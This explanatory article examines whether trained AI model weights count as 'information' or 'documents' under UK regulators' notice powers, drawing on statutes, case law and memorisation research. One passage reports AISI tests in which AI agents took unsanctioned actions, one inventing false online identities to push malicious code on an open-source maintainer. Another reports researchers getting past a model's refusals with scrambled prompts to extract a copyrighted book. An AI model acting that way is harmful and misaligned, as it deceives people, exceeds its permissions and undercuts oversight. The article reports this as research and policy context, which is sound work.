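# Do frontier AI model weights count as "information" or "documents" under UK notice powers?

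## What is a model checkpoint, and why does its legal label matter?

An information notice is a formal demand under a statute that a person give a public authority information or documents, with penalties for refusal. The UK's data protection, competition, financial services and online safety regulators can all make such demands, and they mostly use them to get contracts, emails, accounts, customer records and internal reports. A company that develops artificial intelligence has plenty of these, but it also has the trained model, stored as a set of files on its servers, which few drafters of these statutes are likely to have had in mind.

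Whether a regulator could use an ordinary information notice to obtain those files depends a good deal on whether they count as "information" or "documents". If they do, regulators may already have the power to demand a copy. If they are neither, Parliament would have to create a power that expressly names models, weights, software or testing. The question matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. No British court appears to have ruled on it.

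### Weights and how training sets them

A language model is a very long calculation. A computer turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and ends with a probability for each piece of text that might come next. Weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Programmers specify which multiplications happen and in what order, but they don't write the weights. The model learns these in training, and they determine how it turns inputs into outputs.

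A model with a single weight, w, can illustrate how training works. It predicts an output by multiplying its input by w. If w starts at 0.5 and the right output for an input of 2 is 3, the model predicts 1, and its squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. The slope of that error with respect to w is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so a slightly larger w would reduce the error. The training program subtracts 0.05 times the slope from w, which raises w to 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The prediction is now 1.8 and the squared error is 1.44. After a few dozen more rounds, w is very close to 1.5, which gives the right answer.

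Developers do the same thing to billions or trillions of weights at once. They start from random values, have the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, work out the slope for every weight, and adjust each one slightly. Later stages adjust the same weights again, using examples of good answers and then reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards outputs that score well on some test. No one chooses the value of any particular weight at any stage, or knows in advance what it will be.

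### What a checkpoint folder holds

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment, with any files stored alongside it. Developers save checkpoints throughout training, partly so they can resume after a crash, so one product name can cover many checkpoints. For example, the French company Mistral opened a preview of its Mistral Large 4 model to customers on 6 October 2026 and put the weights online for anyone to download on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The Russian-language report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) adds that the published version had three more weeks of reinforcement learning than the preview. The name Mistral Large 4 therefore covers at least two checkpoints with different weights.

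The folder that a developer publishes for a model of this kind usually contains:

- the weight files, often dozens of them because one would be unwieldy, each with a short header that gives the name, shape and number format of every block of weights;
- a configuration file, a page or so of plain text that sets out the number of layers, their width, the size of the vocabulary and similar facts about the design;
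- the tokenizer files, which list the fragments of text the model works with and the whole number that stands for each;
- smaller items such as default settings, a licence and a model card, which is a description of the model for its users.

A checkpoint saved partway through training is larger. It normally also includes the running averages that the training program keeps for each weight, which can take up more space than the weights, and a record of how far training had got. This extra material is necessary for resuming training where it stopped, but not for using the finished model.

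The weight files make up nearly all of the folder, and their size is easy to work out:

parameters × bytes per parameter = size in bytes

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish parameter counts for their leading models, so Mistral Large 4 serves here as a stand-in. It has about one trillion parameters, which are roughly the same thing as weights. Many developers store each weight in two bytes, which would make the model's files about two terabytes. Compressed to one byte per weight, they would take up one terabyte, and at half a byte, 500 gigabytes. The model uses only about 52 billion parameters at each step, but the files must hold all one trillion because any of them could be needed next. Two terabytes fits on a portable drive and would take about four and a half hours to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, so the practical obstacles to giving a regulator a copy are small.

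What would an official see on opening such a file? Here are four invented weights of a typical size, with the bytes that would represent them in bfloat16, a common two-byte format:

| Weight (rounded) | Bytes in the file |
|---|---|
| 0.0100 | 24 3C |
| −0.0231 | BD BC |
| 0.0046 | 97 3B |
| −0.0008 | 52 BA |

The file is a sequence of two trillion bytes (24 3C BD BC 97 3B 52 BA and so on), with no columns. Someone who read one weight a second nonstop would need about 31,700 years to finish, and would have learned next to nothing about how the model answers a question. Researchers have software that finds meaningful patterns in weights, but that is analysis by another program, which is very different from reading them.

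The folder's configuration file, licence and model card are ordinary text, and it is hard to see how a developer could argue that they are not documents, so the dispute is over the weight files.

### What else it takes to run a model

A checkpoint does nothing until someone loads it into inference code, the program that reads the configuration, arranges the weights in the right layers and carries out the multiplications. This code is free to download for well-known designs, but a frontier developer may have its own private version, without which the weights would be much harder to use. Running the model also takes expensive hardware. Every example in Mistral's model card uses eight graphics processors, the specialised chips that do this arithmetic.

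Only some of a model's safety measures are in its weights. Training can make a model tend to refuse harmful requests, and Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of them on average across three public tests. This tendency comes from the weights, so every copy of them has it, though whoever holds a copy can train it away. Other protections are separate programs that developers run on their own servers to screen what users send and what the model returns. Mistral has warned that these do not pass automatically to people who download the weights and host the model themselves.

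Testers sometimes want those outer protections off. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models by agreement with developers, ran cyber tests on agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It disabled the developers' cyber filters and allowed internet access to measure the most the models could do. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent created false online identities and tried to persuade a maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and AISI identified no real-world harm. Because the test conditions were unusual, the figures are a poor guide to what ordinary customers would encounter, but they give some idea of what might happen if an authority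 ran a frontier model without the developer's filters.

The legal label matters more for weights than for most things a regulator might ask for, mainly because of what handover involves. A company can disclose an internal report without giving away its product. Handover of a model, where the authority receives its own copy, gives the authority the developer's most valuable product in working order. The authority must then guard that copy, since anyone who stole it would have the same model as someone who stole it from the developer. Lending access, where the authority uses or inspects a model that stays under the developer's control, avoids much of this risk.

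### How an information notice works

The procedure varies by statute, but the outline is fairly constant. A regulator carrying out one of its functions, often an investigation, writes to a company and identifies the material it wants, by item or by category. It sets a deadline and usually explains why it needs the material and what will happen if the company does not comply. Section 142 of the Data Protection Act 2018, for instance, requires the data protection regulator to give its reasons and describe the company's right of appeal. The company can then comply, negotiate scope and timing, appeal where the statute allows it, or ask a court to review the decision. It can generally withhold confidential communications with its lawyers.

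Refusing to comply with a notice can be very expensive. The data protection regulator can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, can fine up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, and failure to comply can also be a crime. In its competition investigations, the Competition and Markets Authority can impose a fixed penalty of up to 1% of worldwide turnover, plus a daily penalty until the company complies. For a developer with £20 billion in revenue, all of it counted, the maximum fines would be £800 million, £2 billion and £200 million respectively, before any daily penalty. Regulators rarely impose fines near the maximum. Still, a developer that refused because it was confident weights were not "information" would be taking a large risk on an untested point.

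Suppose a UK regulator is conducting an investigation within its remit that concerns a frontier model, Model M. The developer's British company holds the model's files, so nobody can object that they are abroad and out of reach. The regulator serves a notice on that company demanding "all information and documents relating to Model M, including its trained weights".

Much of this is routine. The developer would have to look for test results, safety assessments, design papers and emails, and might complain that the demand was too wide, as recipients of notices often do. The argument starts with the last four words, which make clear what the regulator wants but cannot give it a power that Parliament has not conferred. If the Act behind the notice extends to "information" and "documents", naming weights in the notice does not make them either. The developer's lawyers would turn to those general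 words, meaning broad statutory language that does not name the thing demanded. They might also ask which of Model M's checkpoints the regulator meant, and whether "trained weights" included the inference code needed to run them.

### The position in December 2026

AISI could not serve this notice. It has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Changing that would take legislation. Britain has no general AI statute and relies on existing regulators in fields such as data protection, competition, product safety and online safety. A government spokesperson conceded in September that this framework may not always be enough (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). In January a parliamentary question asked what the government could do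 to delay or prohibit the release of a model that AISI judged a serious risk in the development of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In his written answer, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to sectoral laws and AISI's partnership with developers, but cited no power to stop a release (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The existing powers belong to the sectoral regulators, so the wording of their notices matters.

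For most of its existence, AISI got what it needed by asking, but that became less certain in the autumn. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had access, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

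On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* said the reason was that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, AISI had seen little sign of the policy before September.

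Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government. Narayan named Google's Gemini 4 Argon among them but did not give a full list, and The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed any loss of access beyond Mythos 5.1. In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan says that a country reliant on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

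On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, renewed the government's call for AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. In the same statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but the measures he listed concern security rules and the reporting of attacks, not access to models.

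On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, urged developers to allow independent testing of their models before release, according to The Brussels Times' *British intelligence warns about AI and Russia*. In the speech, as quoted in LBC's *MI6 tracking ‘potentially catastrophic risks’ linked to AI*, she assumed that regulation would lag behind the technology and urged people "not to wait to be compelled", rather than asking for a statute.

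The next day, a BBC interviewer asked the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, whether the law could force developers to accept testing. Reynolds replied that a legal step might leave the UK without access to frontier models, which come mainly from the United States and China, and that having rules but "no one to regulate" would be no better than having the companies without rules. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reports the exchange.

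Reynolds's argument has some force, because a developer can keep a model out of Britain and Washington showed in the autumn that it is willing to intervene. But the events of that autumn also weaken his argument, because AISI lost access under a purely voluntary system, when there was no legal duty for anyone to resent. His argument is also about policy, namely whether Parliament should pass a new law and whether a regulator would be wise to serve the Model M notice. A court deciding whether weights are "information" would give it little consideration, if any.

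## How do UK statutes define "information" and "document", and does a weights file fit?

No single definition of "information" or "document" applies across UK legislation. The Interpretation Act 1978, which supplies default meanings for many common statutory words, defines "writing" but neither of these terms. Parliament has defined them in individual Acts or left them undefined, so the developer's lawyers in the Model M example would first check which Act the notice came under.

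The statutory wordings fall into three groups. Some Acts allow a regulator to demand "information" and give the word little or no definition. Others define a document as recorded information. The rest define a document as the thing that holds the recorded information, such as a sheet of paper or a hard drive.

### Powers to demand "information"

Ofcom's power looks the widest. Section 100(1) of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets it require "any information" that it needs for its online safety functions. The Act only partly defines "information". Under section 100(10), it includes documents, and providing it includes producing a document. Under section 102, Ofcom can ask for information "in any form (including in electronic form)".

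The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has a comparable power over digital markets. Section 69 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, headed *Power to require information*, lets it require a person to "give specified information". The section does not define "information" or mention documents. But the CMA can "take copies of or extracts from information", and the power applies to information "whether it is stored within or outside the United Kingdom". A person can take an extract from stored data but not from a fact, so "information" in section 69 must include stored data as well as what a person might learn by reading them, which helps a regulator who wants weights.

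Other provisions fit weights less well. A company that receives an Ofcom notice must ensure that what it provides is "accurate in all material respects". Ofcom can check a revenue figure for accuracy, but a weight of −0.0231 is not accurate or inaccurate about anything, though a copy of it can be faithful. Ofcom's officials can also require the company's officers to explain a document, and no officer of an AI developer could explain what most individual weights do. The Competition Act 1998, which governs the CMA's investigations of cartels and abuse of dominance, defines "information" to include "estimates and forecasts", which are claims about the world that can turn out to be wrong.

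A developer could argue from this that Parliament had in mind things that people assert. The argument is reasonable but not very strong, because security camera footage also asserts nothing, and few lawyers would doubt that a regulator could demand it as information.

### Documents as recorded information, and as the things that hold it

Section 59 of the Competition Act 1998 defines "document" to include "information recorded in any form". Section 417 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which covers notices from the financial regulators, uses the same words for "documents". On this wording, recorded information is itself a document, almost regardless of the medium.

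The other kind of definition is based on the medium. Under section 13 of the Civil Evidence Act 1995, a document is "anything in which information of any description is recorded". Rule 31.4 of *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998*, which governs what the parties to a lawsuit must disclose to each other, uses the same wording, and the 1995 Act also put it into the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. None of these provisions gives a power to serve an information notice, but section 114 of the Finance Act 2008 applies the definition to the powers of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, which serves a great many notices.

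HMRC takes the wording literally. Its staff manual (*CH23360*) explains that an electronic document may be "the actual computer or server", a memory stick, a magnetic tape or a floppy disk. Someone who would struggle to produce the original can produce a copy of the information instead.

A definition that begins with "includes" normally adds to a word's ordinary meaning, while one that begins with "means" replaces it. The competition and financial services definitions of "document" use "includes", so if a court decided that weights were not recorded information, regulators under those two Acts could still argue that a computer file is a document in ordinary English.

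The main wordings are these:

| Provision | Who uses it | Key words | Verb | Rule on form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act 2023, ss. 100 and 102 | Ofcom | "any information", which includes documents | provide information, produce a document | any form; a document in a legible form, or one readily made legible |
| Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, s. 69 | CMA | "specified information" | give | as the notice directs |
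| Data Protection Act 2018, s. 142 | Information Commissioner | "information", and since 2025 documents | provide | as the notice directs |
| Competition Act 1998, s. 59 | CMA | document "includes information recorded in any form" | provide information, produce a document | the CMA can require a legible copy |
| Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, s. 417 | financial regulators | documents include "information recorded in any form" | provide information, produce documents | production includes a legible copy, or one readily made legible |
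| Finance Act 2008, s. 114 | HMRC | "anything in which information of any description is recorded" | provide information, produce a document | a copy may be by any means |
| Civil Evidence Act 1995, s. 13, and Civil Procedure Rules, r. 31.4 | courts and litigants | the same as section 114 | disclose, in the Rules | a copy may be by any means |

A company can provide or give information by writing a letter that answers the regulator's question, but it can only produce a document by making the item itself, or a copy of it, available. A developer who faces a demand for "information" about Model M might offer a long and honest description of the model and argue that the word requires nothing more. That reply would not satisfy a demand to produce a document, if the weights file counts as one.

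### What Parliament changed in 2025

The Information Commissioner enforces data protection law. When first passed, section 142 of the Data Protection Act 2018 let the Commissioner issue notices requiring "information" reasonably needed for the Commissioner's functions, but it did not mention documents. Since August 2025, under section 97 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a notice can also require specific documents. Parliament made matching changes to the sections on the limits of a notice, on court orders that enforce it and on the destruction of evidence.

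A developer would argue to any regulator whose Act still refers only to "information" that Parliament, by adding documents in 2025, accepted that the two were different things. On that reading, section 69 of the 2024 digital markets Act gives the CMA a right to be told about Model M but no right to any of its files.

The government's *Data Use and Access Act factsheet ICO* instead calls the change a "clarificatory amendment", meant to make clear that a notice can require documents, implying that the power already existed. A court would not have to accept this, because it decides for itself what the earlier Act meant. But Parliament often legislates to settle a doubt without conceding that the doubt was strong, and the older text gives the government some support. Section 148 of the 2018 Act already made it an offence to destroy or conceal information that a notice had demanded, and a person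 can only destroy recorded information.

The clarification reading is probably the better one. It also fits the Online Safety Act, passed two years earlier, which treats documents as a kind of information. If it is right, a power that mentions only "information" covers existing records, and the developer has a much weaker case for offering a description instead of the file.

The amendment does less to settle the position of weights. Suppose the Commissioner suspects that Model M has memorised patients' medical records and can repeat them. Under the old wording, the developer could have sent a report of its own tests and argued that it had provided the information. Now the Commissioner can expressly demand documents, so the dispute moves to whether the weights file is a document, which the amendment does not answer. Parliament added documents without mentioning models or software, although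 the same Act required ministers to report on AI developers' use of copyright works. The omission is weak evidence of what Parliament intended for weights, because ministers presented the change as a tidying-up, and such a clause is an unlikely place for a decision about AI models.

### How courts came to accept electronic documents

Judges faced the question of whether "document" could stretch beyond paper long before anyone trained a large language model, and nearly always said yes.

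In *Grant v Southwestern and County Properties* (1975), Mr Justice Walton held that a tape recording of a conversation was a document for the purposes of disclosure in a lawsuit, because it conveyed information. The need for a machine to extract that information made no difference in principle. As an example, he said a litigant could not avoid disclosure by keeping papers as microdots, which can be read only with a powerful microscope.

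*Derby v Weldon (No 9)* (1991) took the same approach to a company's computer database. Mr Justice Vinelott held that the database was a document so far as it contained information that someone could retrieve and convert into readable form. The other side did not automatically get unrestricted access to the computer. The court controlled inspection and could consider what information was available, how much of it was necessary for the case and how to avoid disrupting the business.

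In *Rollo v HM Advocate* (1997), a Scottish appeal court held that an electronic notebook, a pocket device for storing notes and telephone numbers, was a document. Police had taken it during a drugs search under a power to seize documents. The court reasoned that the essence of a document is recorded information of some sort, even if that information might need to be translated, decoded or electronically retrieved before anyone could understand it.

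In *Victor Chandler International v Customs and Excise Commissioners* (2000), a bookmaker based in Gibraltar planned to advertise on teletext, the pages of text that broadcasters used to send to television sets. It was an offence to circulate or distribute in the UK an "advertisement or other document" inviting people to bet with a bookmaker abroad. The Court of Appeal decided that the teletext pages would be documents, even though viewers would receive no physical object. The judges relied partly on the always-speaking rule, under which statutory words can apply to inventions unknown when Parliament enacted them.

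These decisions rule out arguing that weights are not a document because they are electronic, need a computer to read them, or must first be decoded. But in those cases, the machine let a person hear a conversation, or read entries, notes or an advertisement that somebody had composed. Decoding a weights file produces a very long list of numbers that nobody composed. Unlike Walton's microdot, which becomes a readable letter under a microscope, the weights would still be numbers at any magnification. The decisions leave open whether this difference matters, because nobody in those cases had reason to raise it. Whether the numbers nevertheless convey something is a separate and harder question.

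The tax cases are closer to Model M, because they involve a public authority using a statutory power against a business. In the High Court's *Demand & Supply Cash & Carry Ltd & Anor v HM Revenue and Customs* (2009), HMRC officers had removed 25 computers from two connected drinks wholesalers and copied the drives. The wholesalers first argued that a computer was not a "document", but their barrister dropped the point at the hearing. Mr Justice Kenneth Parker still addressed it, saying that the definition in section 114 was "plainly broad enough to cover the hard drive of a computer" and that there was also "a welter of authority" from other contexts. His view carries less weight than a ruling on a disputed point, because nobody was arguing the opposite by then. A second judge reached a similar result the next year in *R (Glenn and Co (Essex) Ltd) v HM Revenue and Customs* (2010), holding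 that a power to inspect documents extended to a computer. HMRC had taken 19 computers and a server in that case, according to Mondaq's *Dramatic extension of HMRC powers confirmed*.

HMRC's images of the wholesalers' computers would have included the operating system and whatever programs the wholesalers used, and the wholesalers did not challenge the copying on that ground. A regulator could fairly cite this as evidence that software can pass to an authority inside a "document". But the software was copied only because it was on the same drives as the invoices, and the judge treated the computers as documents because they held information about the business. A drive containing only Model M's weights would have to qualify as a document because of the weights themselves.

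The developer's most interesting argument comes from *Huddleston v Control Risks Information Services* (1987). The claimants suspected that a report was defamatory and wanted to see it before starting a case. The court had a power to order the inspection of "property" at that stage, so they asked to inspect the report as property. Mr Justice Hoffmann accepted that one object could be both property and a document, depending on the purpose of the inspection. Someone who wants to examine the paper, ink or handwriting is inspecting property, while someone who wants to know what the words say is inspecting a document. The claimants wanted to know what the report said, so the power did not help them.

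If the regulator's officials demand Model M so that they can load the weights and put questions to the model, they want the file for what it does when it runs, not for the information recorded in it. On Hoffmann's approach, that looks more like a demand for property, and the power to require "documents" might not extend to it. If they plan to use research software to search the weights for something, such as signs that the model has stored personal data, the exercise is more like reading, and the argument that the power doesn't apply is weaker.

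*Huddleston* is difficult to rely on for two reasons. Hoffmann was distinguishing between a power over property and a power over documents that Parliament had set side by side, and many information-notice provisions have no such pair. The tax cases also suggest that the labels overlap. In *R (H) v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (2002), Mr Justice Stanley Burnton observed that a hard disk was a "document" under value added tax law and "equally a 'thing'", so officers could have seized it under either word. An object can still be a document when an authority has other uses for it. But in all the tax cases officers took computers to find out what was recorded on them, so the judges had no reason to consider an authority that wanted to run a machine rather than read its contents.

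### Testing the words on Model M's files

A weights file easily fits these definitions in many respects. HMRC tells its staff in *CH23320* that a notice to produce a document applies only to one that already exists, and a saved checkpoint does. It has a name, a date and a size, the regulator can identify it in the notice, and the developer can copy it. It is stored as bytes on a drive, just as a spreadsheet is. Phrases such as "in any form" and "of any description" rule out an objection to the file format, and HMRC takes the view in *CH218400* that officers can obtain copies of electronic records "whatever format they are held in".

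The remaining objection is that a list of learned numbers isn't "information" at all. Its strength depends on which family of definition applies, because each weight file starts with a short header that anyone can read and that is information on any view.

The header may be enough by itself to make a weights file a document under the tax legislation, which defines a document as "anything in which information of any description is recorded". The header records information, so the file would meet that definition even if the trillion numbers that follow are not information. The developer would reply that this goes too far, and that it should have to produce only the part that contains the information. HMRC's manual accepts that part of a document can be a document, so a notice could reasonably cover the header alone. But a company that wants to withhold the rest of a document usually needs a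 reason, such as legal privilege or irrelevance, and "the rest is not information" is not a familiar one.

The header helps the regulator less under the competition and financial services definitions, which treat the document as the information itself, "recorded in any form". The header qualifies, but the numbers qualify only if they are information too. The developer's objection is therefore strongest under these two Acts, although the regulator can still fall back on the ordinary meaning of "document", which the word "includes" preserves.

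Under section 59(4) of the Competition Act 1998, the CMA's power to require information also includes power to require any document which it "believes may contain that information". Suppose the CMA suspects that a developer trained Model M to steer shoppers towards its own group's products, and believes the weights may contain information about whether it did. The CMA does not need to show that the information is there, though the weights file must still be a document. But a judge who has been told that the file may contain evidence of an infringement will probably be reluctant to find that it records nothing.

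Where an Act uses only the word "information", as in section 69 of the 2024 Act, the regulator can't rely on a definition of "document". It would have to use the references to storing and copying to persuade the court that the numbers are information. The reference to copying helps the regulator most, because the bytes in a weights file are as easy to copy as any others. The developer would answer that "information" in that section must be relevant to one of the CMA's digital markets functions, and that numbers from which an official can learn nothing can't be relevant to any of them.

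That answer confuses a single weight with the whole set. An official may also learn nothing from one frame of a film or one pixel of a photograph. The developer's better argument is that an official can learn nothing even from the whole set until software has processed it. The disagreement is then about what sort of processing counts. Turning bytes into numbers is clearly the decoding that the court had in mind in *Rollo*. It's much less clear that running a model on a new question is decoding, since the answer depends on the question as well as on the file.

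### Does the copy have to be legible?

Three of the Acts have a rule for information in a form people can't read, which they describe as "recorded otherwise than in legible form" or in very similar words. A binary weights file meets that description. The rules differ in one important way.

The Competition Act gives the CMA an extra power, because its power to require information "includes power to require a copy of it in a legible form". The financial services rule works in a similar way. References to producing a document "include" producing a legible copy or, under an amendment in force since April 2003, a copy in a form from which one can "readily" make a "visible and legible" version. The amendment meant a bank could send a disk instead of printouts. Neither rule expressly exempts an illegible original.

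Section 102(11) of the Online Safety Act 2023 is stricter. For information not recorded legibly, references to producing a document "are" to producing a copy in a legible form, or in a form from which it can readily be made legible, so the company must produce one of these. If Model M's weights cannot be put into legible form, it is hard to see how anyone could produce them as a document under that section, and Ofcom would have to treat them as information of some other kind.

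A weights file can be converted into legible text. The computer stores the first invented weight in the earlier table as the two bytes 24 3C, which a few lines of code turn into 0.01001. The same code would convert every weight in the file, and four significant digits are enough in this format to recover the original bytes exactly. Written out as text, the trillion weights of a model the size of Mistral Large 4 would take up around ten terabytes, about five times the size of the original. Printed at 500 to a page, they would fill two billion pages, but the Online Safety Act doesn't require printing. Its rule is satisfied by a form from which legible text can readily be produced, and on this view the original weights file is already such a form.

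The developer would say that digits are not enough, because a legible copy is one a person can read and learn something from. But in ordinary English a text can be legible without being intelligible, which supports the regulator. Scholars can make out and copy the signs of Linear A, a script from ancient Crete, though nobody has deciphered it. An offence provision about the CMA's notices, reproduced by Better Regulation, also refers to a "legible and intelligible copy", and the extra word would be pointless if legible already meant intelligible. That comparison should not carry much weight, since it comes from a separate provision and drafters often reuse old formulas without thinking hard about each word. The developer would do better to argue that Parliament wrote these rules so that an official who asked for a record would get something to read, and that two billion pages of decimals would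 not serve that purpose.

A court might well accept that this was the purpose and still reject the conclusion. The rules exist to stop companies from using their machines to keep records from regulators. It would be odd if they protected the records that are hardest to read, particularly since a regulator can employ people who know how to analyse them. The developer would also probably gain little by winning the narrower point and supplying text instead of the original file. Because the conversion is exact, an engineer could turn the text back into weights within hours or days, giving the regulator a working copy of Model M.

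### The government's plan to widen the tax definition

In July 2026 the government published *s114 and Sch 36 FA 2008 information powers Draft Legislation*, which would amend section 114 of the Finance Act 2008. A document would become anything "where information of any description is to be found", rather than anything "in which information of any description is recorded". Officers can currently inspect "any computer" and associated equipment used in connection with a relevant document, and the draft would replace those words with "anything". The change would apply once the Finance Bill 2026–27 receives Royal Assent, according to *Government publishes draft Finance Bill legislation*, a summary by ICAEW, the accountants' professional body.

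The explanatory note, *L Day 2026 EN Civil Tax Reforms* (2026), gives the reasons for the change. Parliament passed section 114 when businesses kept most tax records as separate documents on a computer they controlled. Now there may be no single computer to inspect, and information showing how a company's software produced its tax figures "may not exist as a separate document". The government wants the new wording to cover, among other things, "software applications and logic".

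If the draft becomes law, the argument that weights record nothing would be much harder to make against HMRC, because information that a model generates on request could arguably "be found" in the weights. For example, a business might use Model M to classify its sales for value added tax, and HMRC might want to check how the model did it. Officers could also require reasonable assistance from a person who "created, developed or produced" the thing they were inspecting, which could mean the developer. HMRC would still need a tax reason for asking, and according to the note, the clause creates no free-standing power to obtain information.

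The draft also suggests that "recorded" may not already cover software logic, since HMRC would otherwise have less need of new words. A developer facing a notice under any of the "recorded" definitions could make this argument. The inference has the same weakness as the one from the Commissioner's 2025 amendment, because the note describes the new clause as clarifying how section 114 applies to modern systems. It is a little stronger here, though, because in 2025 the government said that the Commissioner could already demand documents, while in 2026 it identified information that existing documents might not contain and proposed different words to reach it. A set of weights is closer to that kind of information than to a missing invoice.

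## Do trained weights record information, or are they a program?

Nearly every definition of "document" in the notice powers depends on recorded information, so a regulator who wants Model M's weights must show that those numbers record information. A model with only two numbers is a useful first example because a reader can see everything in it.

### What a fitted line records

A courier firm times five deliveries. Trips of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 kilometres take 7, 9, 14, 15 and 20 minutes. An analyst then looks for the straight line that comes closest to these points, which means the line with the smallest total of squared errors. The average distance is 3 and the average time is 13, so the standard formula gives:

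slope = sum of (distance − 3) × (time − 13) ÷ sum of (distance − 3)² = 32 ÷ 10 = 3.2

intercept = 13 − 3.2 × 3 = 3.4

predicted minutes = 3.4 + 3.2 × kilometres

The analyst saves 3.4 and 3.2 in a file and deletes the timings. The file still records something about those trips. Each extra kilometre added about 3.2 minutes, and about 3.4 minutes went on things that don't depend on distance, such as parking and finding the door. An inspector who suspected the firm of setting impossible schedules would find that useful.

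The file does not record how long each of the five deliveries took, though. Nobody could work that out from the two numbers, because trips of 6.6, 9.8, 13, 16.2 and 19.4 minutes would have produced the same line, as would any number of other sets.

Suppose instead that the analyst had timed only two trips, 1 kilometre in 7 minutes and 5 kilometres in 20. The best line passes through both points, with an intercept of 3.75 and a slope of 3.25. Anyone who knows the two distances can use the formula to recover 7 and 20 exactly, so the file holds a copy of both timings even though neither figure appears in it.

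Both files are also instructions to multiply the distance by one number and add the other. So one small file can hold a copy of some data, hold information about the data and work as instructions for a calculation. These descriptions are compatible, although lawyers in disputes about AI models often treat "copy", "information" and "program" as alternatives. The five-trip file contains information and works as instructions, but it doesn't contain a copy.

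A reader can understand the 3.2 in the courier's file once told that it is a number of minutes per kilometre, but a single weight in Model M's file means nothing to them.

### From two numbers to a trillion

An engineer can test whether the weights, as a set, hold information by changing them and leaving everything else the same. Before training, a model has the same number of weights as afterwards, in files of the same size, but their values are random. If the engineer loads that version and asks for the year of the Great Fire of London, the answer is gibberish. If the engineer then loads the trained weights on the same machine, with no internet connection, the answer is 1666. The date was not in the question or in the inference code, which is the same in both cases, so it must have come from the weights.

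A judge would probably read "information" in an Act in something near its ordinary sense, as content from which somebody could learn something. Trained weights meet that test, unlike the random weights in an untrained file. A regulator might be tempted to rely on the engineering sense instead, which measures information in bits. But a two-terabyte file of random noise is full of information in that sense, so the word would cover anything on a computer.

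A developer could reasonably reply that a model works out some answers instead of recording them. A pocket calculator works out that 17 × 23 is 391 without having a record of the answer. Model M may do something similar when it answers a question that no one has asked before, in which case the answer was not recorded anywhere until the model ran. This is a fair description of much of what language models do, and it limits what a regulator can claim, because a model's answer to a new question is often evidence of what the model can do rather than an extract from a record.

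The reply doesn't work for facts that can't be calculated, such as the year of a fire or the words of a song. A model that supplies these without looking them up must hold them in some form. Researchers have measured how much models hold by trying to extract whole books from them.

### How much text comes back out

Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, studied models whose weights anyone can download, so they could see the probability the model gave to every possible next token, or fragment of text. At short intervals through each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the chance that it would continue with exactly the next 50. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the chance was at least one in two for passages covering about 42% of the first Harry Potter book.

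This is a demanding test, because a model must give each correct token an average probability of about 98.6% to have an even chance of getting 50 in a row right. At 50% per token, the chance would be less than one in a thousand trillion. The same measure gave about 4% for an earlier Meta model of similar size, and 0.13% for Llama 3.1 70B on *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel. Most of the books the team tested had results closer to those for *Sandman Slim*. But given only the opening few tokens, Llama 3.1 70B could produce nearly the whole of the Harry Potter book, almost word for word.

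Those were open models without a developer's filters. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), by Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues, tested commercial products. The researchers gave each model the beginning of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue, counting only long stretches that matched the original almost exactly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book and xAI's Grok 3 returned 70.3%, without the researchers trying to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned 95.8%, but only after the researchers had tried many scrambled versions of the opening request until one got past its refusals. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took far more attempts and returned only 4% before refusing to continue. All four models date from the first half of 2025 and their developers have since replaced them, so the percentages are a poor guide to current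 products. The results do show that a model can hold a book while its developer's safeguards mostly keep users from seeing it.

Those experiments used famous books, which appear in training data many times. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead trained hundreds of small models on strings of random bits. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model could predict them only by memorising them. The researchers found that the models could memorise about 3.6 bits per weight.

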